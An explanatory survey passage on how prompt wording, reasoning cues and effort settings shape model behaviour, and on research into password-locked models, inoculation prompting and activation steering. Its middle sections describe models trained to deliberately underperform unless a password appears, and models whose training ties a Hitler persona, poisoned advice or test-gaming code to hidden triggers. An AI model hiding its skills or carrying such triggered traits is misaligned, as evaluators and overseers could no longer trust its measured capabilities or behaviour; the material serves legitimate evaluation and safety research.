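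| Model | More successful instruction | Success (%) | Less successful instruction | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100 | "switch on the hot plate" | 2 |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100 | "turn on the stove" | 6 |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69 | The same without "purple" | 8 |

Each figure for π0.5 comes from 50 trials and each figure for π0 from 72, so differences this large can't be chance. Watts and Cui searched for pairs with large gaps, so these differences are not typical. Although the version of π0 they used had already been trained on rephrased instructions, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised its success rate by 44 points in one task.

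Some edits had opposite effects in different physical tasks. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" gained 61 points in one task and lost 30 in another. Here too, the effect of the wording depended on the item, in this case the task.

π0.5 was more sensitive to wording on tasks from its fine-tuning. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of instructions that differed by one edit. On fine-tuning tasks, 44% of pairs had a statistically significant gap of at least 18 points. On other tasks, only 5% did, about what chance would produce.

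Deliberately convoluted instructions showed the same contrast, cutting success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuning tasks but only from 52% to 48% on the others. Watts and Cui suggest that language affects the robot's behaviour only where training has taught the model to use it. On an unfamiliar task, the model may be choosing its movements mainly from the image, so low sensitivity to rewording can mean that the instruction has little influence.

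Watts and Cui also measured how much π0 improved with the best wording they could find. With standard instructions, its success rate was 21 points lower on tasks whose instructions contained unfamiliar nouns than on tasks with familiar ones. Searching for the best phrase for each task reduced the difference to 3 points, which means that much of π0's apparent inability to handle new objects was a problem with the wording.

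Testing many phrasings of every new instruction is impractical, so Watts and Cui looked for general rules. They scored thousands of phrases on other tasks, and a language model turned the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of changing it to "dish". A second model used the rules to rewrite each instruction once, before the robot moved. On 363 requests from people who had watched videos of the tasks, this raised π0's success rate from 23% to about 28%. Rewriting with the rules did 11% better, in relative terms, than rewriting without them, so the rules accounted for part of the gain. On π0.5, similar rules raised success on the fine-tuning tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% but made no difference on the other tasks.

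## Models that reason without being asked

"Let's think step by step" was useful in 2022 because models usually answered maths problems without showing any working. From late 2024, developers trained models to write out their reasoning under almost any prompt, so adding the phrase helped much less.

### How reasoning became the default

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) describes how models came to reason without being asked. At first, users had to ask for intermediate steps, and the results depended on how they phrased the request. In 2022, a method called STaR trained models to produce these steps. The model writes reasoning for many problems, trains on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the cycle. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 use reinforcement learning, with simple rules to check the final answer. Rewarding right answers was enough to produce long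 reasoning in which the model backtracks, rechecks its steps and tries other approaches.

A model can learn to reason without being asked even if training rewards only right answers. Suppose a model writes out its working in 20 of 100 responses. It is right 60% of the time with working and 20% of the time without, so 12 of the right answers include working and 16 don't. If the model trains only on those 28 answers and copies their mix, it will show its working 43% of the time. Two more rounds raise this to 69% and then 87%.

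Group relative policy optimisation, the form of reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, compares each response with others to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the 100 responses have an average reward of 0.28 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Responses that show working have an average advantage of +0.71, and those that don't average −0.18.

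DeepSeek included a cue in every prompt it used to train R1-Zero, its first model of this kind. The cue was an instruction to reason before answering and to put the reasoning inside tags. Users of the finished R1 didn't need to type such an instruction, but DeepSeek warned that the model sometimes skipped its reasoning, and recommended having software write the opening tag at the start of each reply. Wang and Zhou had found a similar effect in base models, where the first token often determined whether any reasoning followed.

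If a cue affects only how often a model reasons, and not how well, its effect on accuracy is

gain = (chance of reasoning with the cue − chance without it) × (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without it)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% when it reasons and 20% when it doesn't. A cue that raises the chance of reasoning from 5% to 90% adds 51 percentage points to accuracy. If the model already reasons 99% of the time, a cue that makes it reason every time adds only 0.6 points.

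### "Think step by step" against a direct answer

The Wharton team that tested politeness also measured how much "think step by step" still helped. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the same 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times in each condition. One prompt ended with "Think step by step." Another told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking". The third had no instruction about reasoning and also left out the line specifying the answer format.

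Five of the models were not reasoning models. The cue raised their average accuracy compared with the direct-answer prompt, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant.

Results were worse when the team counted only questions that a model got right all 25 times. Sonnet gained 10.1 points by this standard and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models got significantly worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points, or 34 questions.

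A model can improve on average and still become less dependable, because even rare errors can keep it from answering a question correctly every time. For example, a test might ask 100 questions 25 times each. If a model always gets the 40 easy questions right and gets the 60 hard ones right 20% of the time, it averages 52% and has perfect records on 40 questions. If a cue raises accuracy on the hard questions to 40% but lowers it on the easy ones to 98%, the average rises to 63%. But the chance of getting an easy question right all 25 times is 0.98 to the power of 25, or about 0.60, so only about 24 perfect records remain. Meincke and colleagues similarly explain their results by saying that reasoning helped on difficult questions but added variability that caused errors on easy ones.

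The cue had little effect on the average accuracy of the three reasoning models, which rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered right every time also fell, by 13.1 points. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds. These models could reason before replying even with the direct-answer prompt, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of requesting reasoning beyond what the models already do.

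With no instruction, most of the models wrote brief reasoning before answering, even those that were not reasoning models. The direct-answer prompt had suppressed this habit, which affects how to read all the gains. Part of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 13.5-point gain, for example, reflects the harm done by that prompt. Kojima and colleagues' baseline had a similar weakness. The Wharton team also found that changing the cue's wording made a negligible difference, whereas scores varied by 33 points among encouraging phrases in 2022.

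### Three prompts for a law school test

Ku's own experiments used the LSAT, a multiple-choice admission test for law schools that covers logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Ku gave eight reasoning models three kinds of prompt. The minimal prompt asked for the answer. The structured prompt told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and to identify the premises and conclusion, eliminate each wrong option with reasons, and then confirm its choice. The third prompt told the model to reply with only the letter of the answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,037 questions from ten past tests.

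| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed statistically that any differences were smaller than two points. But the structured prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on logical reasoning, the part of the test that the prompt's instructions were meant to help with.

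The best models got only about one question in fifty wrong, so they had little room to improve. The two small models had plenty of room, but the structured prompt didn't reliably help them either, though their scores varied too much to rule out a small effect. Because some models' training data may have included the older questions, Ku repeated the comparison on a 77-question test from April 2025, later than any of the models' training data. The small Llama model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a statistically significant difference. The larger set showed no such difference, which is a good reason to distrust a prompt's success on a few dozen questions.

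In 2022, a model given the letter-only prompt would have had nowhere to write its working. A reasoning model writes its reasoning in a separate section before the reply, so the instruction shortens only the reply. Ku then switched off that section for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight models that allowed it. Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning. For a model that normally gets 98% right, an 8-point drop means about five times as many mistakes. The benefit of reasoning could be larger still, because a model with the separate section switched off may write some working in its reply.

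A model that reasons by default can still reason badly. The two small models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and their own reasoning has the same format and style. On a question about the history of paper money in Massachusetts, DeepSeek-R1 found the assumption the argument needed. The 7-billion-weight model wrote a similar-looking analysis but chose an irrelevant assumption about playing cards.

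### Strings that models train on

Users and developers often want to control how much a model reasons, since reasoning takes time and costs money. One way is to train the model to respond to a special string.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, reason by default. Typing "/no_think" in a message turns the reasoning off, and "/think" turns it back on. Alibaba fine-tuned the models on examples in which "/think" came with a reasoned response and "/no_think" with an immediate one, much as Google had trained T5 to summarize text labeled "summarize:". The Qwen3 technical report (Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that inserted the two strings at random points in conversations. The 32-billion-weight model scored 88.7 out of 100 for using the right mode after fine-tuning, and 98.9 after a further round of reinforcement learning.

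Qwen3 also has a stricter switch, which a developer sets in software. It puts an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, and the model continues as though it had finished reasoning. In July 2025 the Qwen team abandoned the combined design and began releasing separate reasoning and non-reasoning models, saying that this improved quality.

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, have three reasoning levels instead of an on-off switch. A developer sets the level by adding a line such as "Reasoning: high" to the system message, a part of the prompt that gives general instructions for a conversation. OpenAI trained the models to write longer reasoning, on average, at higher levels.

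Such strings work only on models trained to recognise them. Another company's model would treat "/no_think" as unusual text, though a capable one might infer its meaning.

### Words that software intercepts

A word in a prompt can also work without any help from the model, if a program reads the prompt first. In April 2025, Anthropic advised users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to type "think" when they wanted more reasoning. The company listed four phrases in increasing order of strength: "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink". Willison (2025), in *Claude Code*, wanted to know whether the model or the software was responding to these words, and found the answer in the program's code:

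| Text in the user's message | Number set by the software |
|---|---|
| "think" | 4,000 |
| "think hard", "think more", "think deeply", "think a lot", "think about it" or "megathink" | 10,000 |
| "think harder", "think longer", "think intensely", "think very hard" or "ultrathink" | 31,999 |

Willison took the number to be a budget of reasoning tokens, which fits Anthropic's description. "Think harder" and "ultrathink" had the same budget, although Anthropic had listed them as different levels.

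The software searched for each string anywhere in the message, regardless of meaning, so "I think the bug is on the login page" would have set a budget of 4,000. "Don't think about it" would have set 10,000, because it contains "think about it". This kind of switch works whenever the string appears, even if the user didn't intend it. It also works only inside the program. If a developer had sent "ultrathink" directly to the model, any effect would have depended on how the model responded to the word.

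Anthropic's March 2026 release notes for Claude Code describe "ultrathink" as "re-introduced", now as a way to get high effort for one turn. According to *Model configuration*, in Anthropic's current documentation, the software still recognises "ultrathink" and adds an instruction to the prompt. "Think", "think hard" and "think more" now reach the model as ordinary text.

Typing "ultrathink" in the terminal can also raise the effort setting for that turn to "xhigh", the second-highest level. claudefa.st, an independent guide to the program, dates this addition to 26 October 2026. The word appears in rainbow colours when it will have this effect. It won't if an organisation has capped the effort level, or if the word is inside quotation marks or a file path, so the matching is more careful than in 2025. "Ultrathink" now combines an intercepted word, an instruction in plain English and a change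 of setting, so a better answer after typing it doesn't show which of the three helped.

### Settings outside the prompt

Developers who call a model through an API can usually control its reasoning with a separate field in the request, without changing the prompt. Anthropic's effort parameter has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. It affects everything the model writes, including its reasoning, replies and tool calls. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

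The effort setting controls reasoning only loosely. At low effort, Claude still reasons about problems that are hard enough, but less than it would at a higher level. No level guarantees reasoning on every request, and the amount tends to fall as a conversation gets longer. The levels also differ between models. In Anthropic's tests on coding and office work, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort did at least as well as Opus 5 at high. A developer who needs a firm limit has to cap the total number of tokens, and the response then stops at the cap even if the model hasn't finished.

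Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the system writes the chosen effort level into the prompt before the model processes it. The effort parameter therefore resembles the "Reasoning: high" line in gpt-oss. Anthropic doesn't explain how Claude learned to respond to the level, but it was probably through training. If so, the company's software always writes the cue in the form used in training. Unlike a cue the developer writes, it can't be weakened by a poor choice of words.

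Turning reasoning off altogether is a different setting, and fewer models now allow it. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists what each model accepts ("thinking" is the company's name for reasoning before the reply):

| Model | Effect of a request to disable thinking |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Thinking is off |
| Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 | Thinking is off, but only at high effort or below |
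| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Error, though another setting stops thinking before the first reply |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Error |

Even Fable 5.2 can answer an easy question without reasoning first, especially at lower effort. At high effort and above, it reasons before almost every reply.

Some models let developers turn thinking off, and the setting works reliably but can have side effects. With thinking off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool command as ordinary text, so the command never runs. It can also leave the tags that mark its reasoning in the visible reply. Anthropic advises developers who turn thinking off to remove any instruction not to think from the prompt, because such instructions make the stray tags more common. The company recommends leaving thinking on at low effort instead, which does better on most tasks at a similar cost.

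Effort can also help show why a model failed. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends raising the effort if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests. It recommends a more capable model if Claude had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. This is a rough, practical version of the distinction between elicitation and capability.

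### What wording still does

Ordinary phrases still influence models that have these controls. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage reasoning, or "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage it. Developers can put similar guidance in the system message to apply it to the whole conversation. Anthropic warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and recommends trying a more direct version if the first one fails.

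Phrases that discourage reasoning have become less reliable on some of the newest models. In Anthropic's tests, the instruction to answer directly did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, and it is also unreliable on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic does not report this problem for the phrase that encourages reasoning. For both models, it recommends lowering the effort when less reasoning is wanted. Anthropic has not published success rates for any of these phrases. It advises developers to run samples of their own requests with and without the phrase, then compare how often the model reasons and how good the answers are. Amazon's cloud service AWS, which also offers Claude, warns that discouraging reasoning may lower quality on tasks that need it.

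A prompt can also influence the content of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, worked examples affect how Claude reasons about similar problems. For Opus 4.6, which sometimes reasoned for too long, the guide offers an instruction to choose one approach and keep to it unless new information contradicts it. The guide also says that a general request such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. Ku's results are consistent with this, since the detailed LSAT method did no better than just asking for the answer.

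OpenAI similarly advised developers in its 2025 guide to reasoning models to avoid prompts such as "think step by step", because the models already reason internally and the instruction can make results worse. But for GPT-4.1, which was not a reasoning model, OpenAI recommended asking for explicit planning, and reported that this raised the success rate on a test of software repairs by 4%. For GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, it suggested asking for a brief summary of the reasoning at the start of the answer.

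Anthropic likewise keeps the old cue as a fallback for when thinking is off. Developers can ask Claude to think through a problem before answering, and to put the final answer in tags so that software can find it. Kojima and colleagues' second phrase, "Therefore, the answer is", served the same purpose as the tags in 2022. On some newer models, however, asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply can lead to a refusal. Anthropic shows users only a summary of the raw reasoning, and these models may treat the request as an attempt to extract the raw version.

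The word "think" has sometimes had more effect than users wanted. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it warned in its prompting guide that the model was particularly sensitive to "think" and related words when thinking was off, and suggested "consider", "believe" or "evaluate" instead. Perhaps the model's training had tied "think", but not its near-synonyms, to the separate reasoning section. The current guide's section on thinking no longer includes this warning.

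Other cues can stop being useful in the same way. Asking Claude to check its answer before finishing reliably catches errors on most models, especially in coding and maths. Opus 5 already checks its own work, so the request makes it check too much, wasting time and tokens. Emphatic instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" once helped with models that used their tools too rarely, but they can make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools unnecessarily. Anthropic recommends replacing them with a plain "Use this tool when...".

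## Skills tied to a password in training

When a model fails a test, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the prompt didn't elicit it. Researchers can remove that doubt by training a model to use a skill only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, much as Alibaba tied a way of answering to "/no_think". Because they know the model has the skill, they can test which methods elicit it without the phrase.

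### Building a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues collected answers to the same kinds of problem from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then trained the strong model to imitate both, depending on whether the prompt contained a password:

training data = {(password + problem + password, strong answer)} and {(problem, weak answer)}

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Eighty percent of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish," so the model couldn't learn to treat any odd sentence as the password.

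The strong models had 7 billion weights, and most of the weak ones had 1 billion. The weak models were first trained to imitate good answers, so their own answers were real attempts at the problem. Without the password, a locked model's answers therefore look like real attempts by a weak model.

### Recovering the hidden skill

The team then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. They fine-tuned the models on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's own answers. The reinforcement learning results in the table are for models locked to imitate a weak model with 1 billion weights.

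| Task | Problems in the dataset | Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | One was often enough to recover most of the skill | Recovered most of the skill |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | One was often enough to recover most of the skill | Did much worse |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | A few helped a lot, but scores stayed well below those with the password | Recovered most of the skill |
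| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred recovered most of the skill | – |

Krasheninnikov (2024), who co-wrote *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, said in a talk about the study that maths needed eight examples. MMLU probably needed more because each demonstration is a single letter, which carries at most two bits of information when there are four options. A page of maths working shows the model far more about the kind of answer wanted.

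Fine-tuning recovered less when the demonstrations were poor. When they came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests. For example, Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous skills.

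Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked a model's skills in others. The team tested this on models locked with a different password for each subject. In maths, the skill returned in all the subjects, while on MMLU the result depended on the subject. These locks were also less effective even before fine-tuning, since the models did better without the right password, and worse with it, than models with a single password.

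Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer. In one of the methods, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If it gets 2% of problems right without the password, about 13 of the 640 answers will be right. These make up a fifth of the 64 it trains on, so the next round should go better. If it gets only one problem in 10,000 right, the chance of getting any right answers in a round is about 6%. This is roughly what happened in maths, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-weight model so bad that it gave the locked model few right answers to learn from. Locked models that imitated a better weak model recovered more. Fine-tuning first on a few answers of middling quality also helped.

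### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues did not design their locks to resist clever prompts, so their study provides little evidence about how well prompting works. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting directly, on both ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind. The tougher models were built with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal activity on the task unless the password is present.

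On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the skill of the circuit-broken models. Combining methods tended to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access.

Whether a prompt can bring out the locked skill therefore depends on the task and on how the developer trained the model to hide it. In the earlier study, every prompt used to lock the MMLU models included a correct worked example. The models learned to answer badly anyway, so an evaluator who added one correct example would have seen no improvement.

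### A score as a lower bound

As Jiang and colleagues noted about factual knowledge, a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. That holds even for the best of many prompts:

capability ≥ best score among the prompts tried

In a made-up example, a locked model solves 12% of a set of maths problems when asked directly. An evaluator tries 50 other wordings, and the best scores 17%. Fine-tuning on eight worked solutions raises the score to 46%, and the password, which the evaluator doesn't know, raises it to 48%. If the evaluator stopped after the 50 wordings and concluded that the model could solve only 17% of the problems, that estimate would be 31 points too low, and the small differences between wordings would give no sign of the error.

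Trying more wordings helps only if the ones that work aren't too rare. If one in every 10,000 prompts the evaluator might write unlocks the skill, an evaluator who tries 100 has a probability of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, of finding one. Trying 1,000 raises that to about 10%.

The best of many scores can also be too high by luck. If 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 20%, each score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 27%. The evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

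Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Evaluators know in advance that a password-locked model has the hidden skill, but they don't know this about an ordinary model. To check whether fine-tuning taught an ordinary model its maths, an evaluator could fine-tune a model known to be weak at maths on the same eight solutions. If the weak model barely improves, the solutions probably didn't teach the first model its maths either.

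### How far locked models resemble ordinary ones

Ordinary models sometimes perform below their ability without anyone intending it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. But they say only a few such cases are known, which is why they built their own.

A locked model can follow one simple rule about whether the password is present, while an ordinary model's failure may depend on the prompt in much more complicated ways. Locked models have also been trained directly on good answers to the tested task, so those answers may be easier to recover than a skill that an ordinary model learned incidentally. In a post about the study, Roger and Greenblatt warn that these differences could make recovery look too easy. They add that it could also look too hard, because nothing in an ordinary model's training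 taught it to perform badly, and fine-tuning on good answers in a few areas usually carries over to many others.

The team trained small networks, with 18 million weights, to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as networks that learned the whole skill first and were locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

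Another result suggests that some locks were fragile. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved the locked model's accuracy. Those answers could not have taught it the skill, so the extra training must have disturbed the lock. The effect was too small to explain the gains from good demonstrations.

Locked models are therefore most useful for catching bad methods. If a method misses a skill that researchers know is there, its failure to find a skill in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A method that finds the skill in a locked model could still miss one in an ordinary model.

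### Tying an unwanted trait to an instruction

In 2025 two teams used the same kind of link to keep a model from learning a bad habit from its training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained the model on examples with an added instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, then left the instruction out when they tested the model.

One of their experiments fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. On unrelated requests in English, the model then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The team repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish examples only. When the prompt left out that instruction, the new model reliably replied in French and never in Spanish. Putting a matching instruction in front of the French examples instead had the opposite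 result.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction leaves training with less to change. At each token, training pushes up the model's score for the correct next token in proportion to

1 − p

where p is the probability that the model already gives that token. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after an English question, but 0.95 when the prompt also says to speak Spanish. The push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so there is much less pressure to make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

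The instruction doesn't have to describe the trait explicitly. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." That sentence then reduced the use of Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. They had tied "You are Alice." to capital letters in the same way, but it had a weaker effect.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested how to choose the instruction. In four of five cases, instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training did more to prevent it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This supports Tan and colleagues' explanation, but the fifth case doesn't. In that case, a Qwen 2 base model was learning to write code that passed the visible test and failed on other inputs. None of the instructions made it do this before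 training, yet they still reduced the habit. Perhaps the model learned during training to associate the habit with the instruction.

Small changes in wording mattered here too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

### Leakage to similar prompts

Inoculation ties a trait to an instruction but doesn't remove the trait, so the instruction can bring it back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that this effect can be strong and that many other prompts can produce it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for a particular format. When the team asked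 the model to give its name in that format, it said Hitler 31% of the time.

They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This training failed to suppress the persona in one model, which they left out of the later tests. Seven of the other nine named Hitler in at most 1% of replies when the prompt had no instruction. With the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%, far above the original 31%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, often brought the persona back.

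One instruction leaked less widely. It was about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, and the persona returned only when the prompt was very close to the original.

A trait can become tied to a context without any instruction. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question added "in the maritime industry". A clean result on standard questions is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a trait, just as a low score is weak evidence that it lacks a skill.

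Leakage also depends on which model wrote the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions incorrectly, using prompts that instructed it to do so, then tested it on unrelated questions. With the same instruction in the prompt, 21.6% of its answers were harmful or hostile if another model had written the training examples, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written the examples, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning had no such effect.

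In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned first, 6.3% after training on answers from a model that had, and 3.1% when the training examples also included the reasoning. Most of the drop therefore occurred without any reasoning text in the examples.

Locked models saw many wrong passwords in training, whereas an inoculated model usually sees the same instruction on every example. That lack of contrast may be why the inoculated trait leaks to so many other prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a remedy, keeping the instruction on some examples and giving others a prompt that didn't call for the trait. Across six set-ups, a single neutral prompt reduced average leakage, and a variety of prompts reduced it further. However, when the unwanted trait was a poetic style, the single neutral prompt made leakage worse.

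Another approach replaces the English instruction with a new token the model learns during training, so that users can't type the trigger. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), typing the trait's English name made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in models trained with ordinary words, and at most 8% in models trained with a learned token. But in one of the three model families, the token also weakened a trait the researchers wanted to keep.

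A trait tied to a learned token can also appear without the token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested prompts that left out the token but used words that models had offered as synonyms for it. All of these prompts raised misalignment after the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, but they had no effect before.

Similarity in wording only roughly predicts which prompts will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produced in the model just before it replied. The closer that state was to the one in training, the more the trait returned, and this closeness was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and comes from two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two behaviours.

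## What the phrase changes inside the model

To find out how a cue produces its effect, researchers record the network's internal activity. They then change that activity while keeping the prompt the same, to test whether it causes the behaviour.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called an activation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, each list has 1,536 numbers. Every layer updates the lists by addition:

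new activation = old activation + outputs of the attention heads + output of a part that works on each token separately

Attention heads move information between tokens. When a prompt consists of an article followed by "TL;DR:", they move information from the article to the final colon, where the model predicts the next token.

Because the layers work by adding numbers, an experimenter can add some too. The usual experiment begins by running the model on many texts with the cue and many without it, and averaging the activations for each group:

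d = average activation with the cue − average activation without it

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one text. The experimenter then runs the model without the cue and changes each activation h to h + αd, where the list d is a steering vector and α sets the strength.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) with the cue and (1, 1) without it. Then d is (2, 0). Adding d with α at 1 changes an activation of (0, 4) in a new run to (2, 4). The second number, which might represent the article's topic, stays the same. If the model now writes a summary, adding d was enough to cause it.

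### Task vectors and function vectors

The first results of this kind for whole tasks came from prompts with solved examples. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the model should answer "Yellow". They ran the model on the examples followed by "Plum →" instead of "Corn →", and copied the activation at the last arrow from a middle layer, so the copy contained nothing about corn. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's activation with the copy.

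The copied activation, called a task vector, could largely replace the examples. Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, models given the vector instead of examples kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The vector could also override examples of a different task. When the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from examples of the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

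Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry this information. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which made the task hard to recognise. They then replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average output on examples with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they picked the ten heads, out of 448, that raised it most. A function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

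Adding the function vector to a prompt with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, such as giving opposites and capital cities, from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The researchers tested only questions that the model got right with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the few-shot performance the vector restores. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

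Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers that finds the answer, rather than containing the answer itself. This is good evidence for the task-inference account because it separates choosing a task from the skill of doing it.

Both studies used short, simple tasks, and Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the vectors tended to work only when taken from the colon just before the answer, and the function vectors it tested did not work on Gemma 3 models. How the vectors form and take effect remains poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025).

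### Instructions and examples take different routes

A cue such as "TL;DR:" is closer to an instruction than to a set of solved examples. A model might represent a task the same way whether the prompt gives an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city:", or examples, such as a list of countries with their capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions and examples produce the same internal activity.

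The team used about 50 simple tasks and focused on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, both base and instruction-tuned. To find the attention heads that matter for instructions, they needed prompts that resembled an instruction but gave no information about the task. They used random tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks, matched for length and for the probability the model assigned them.

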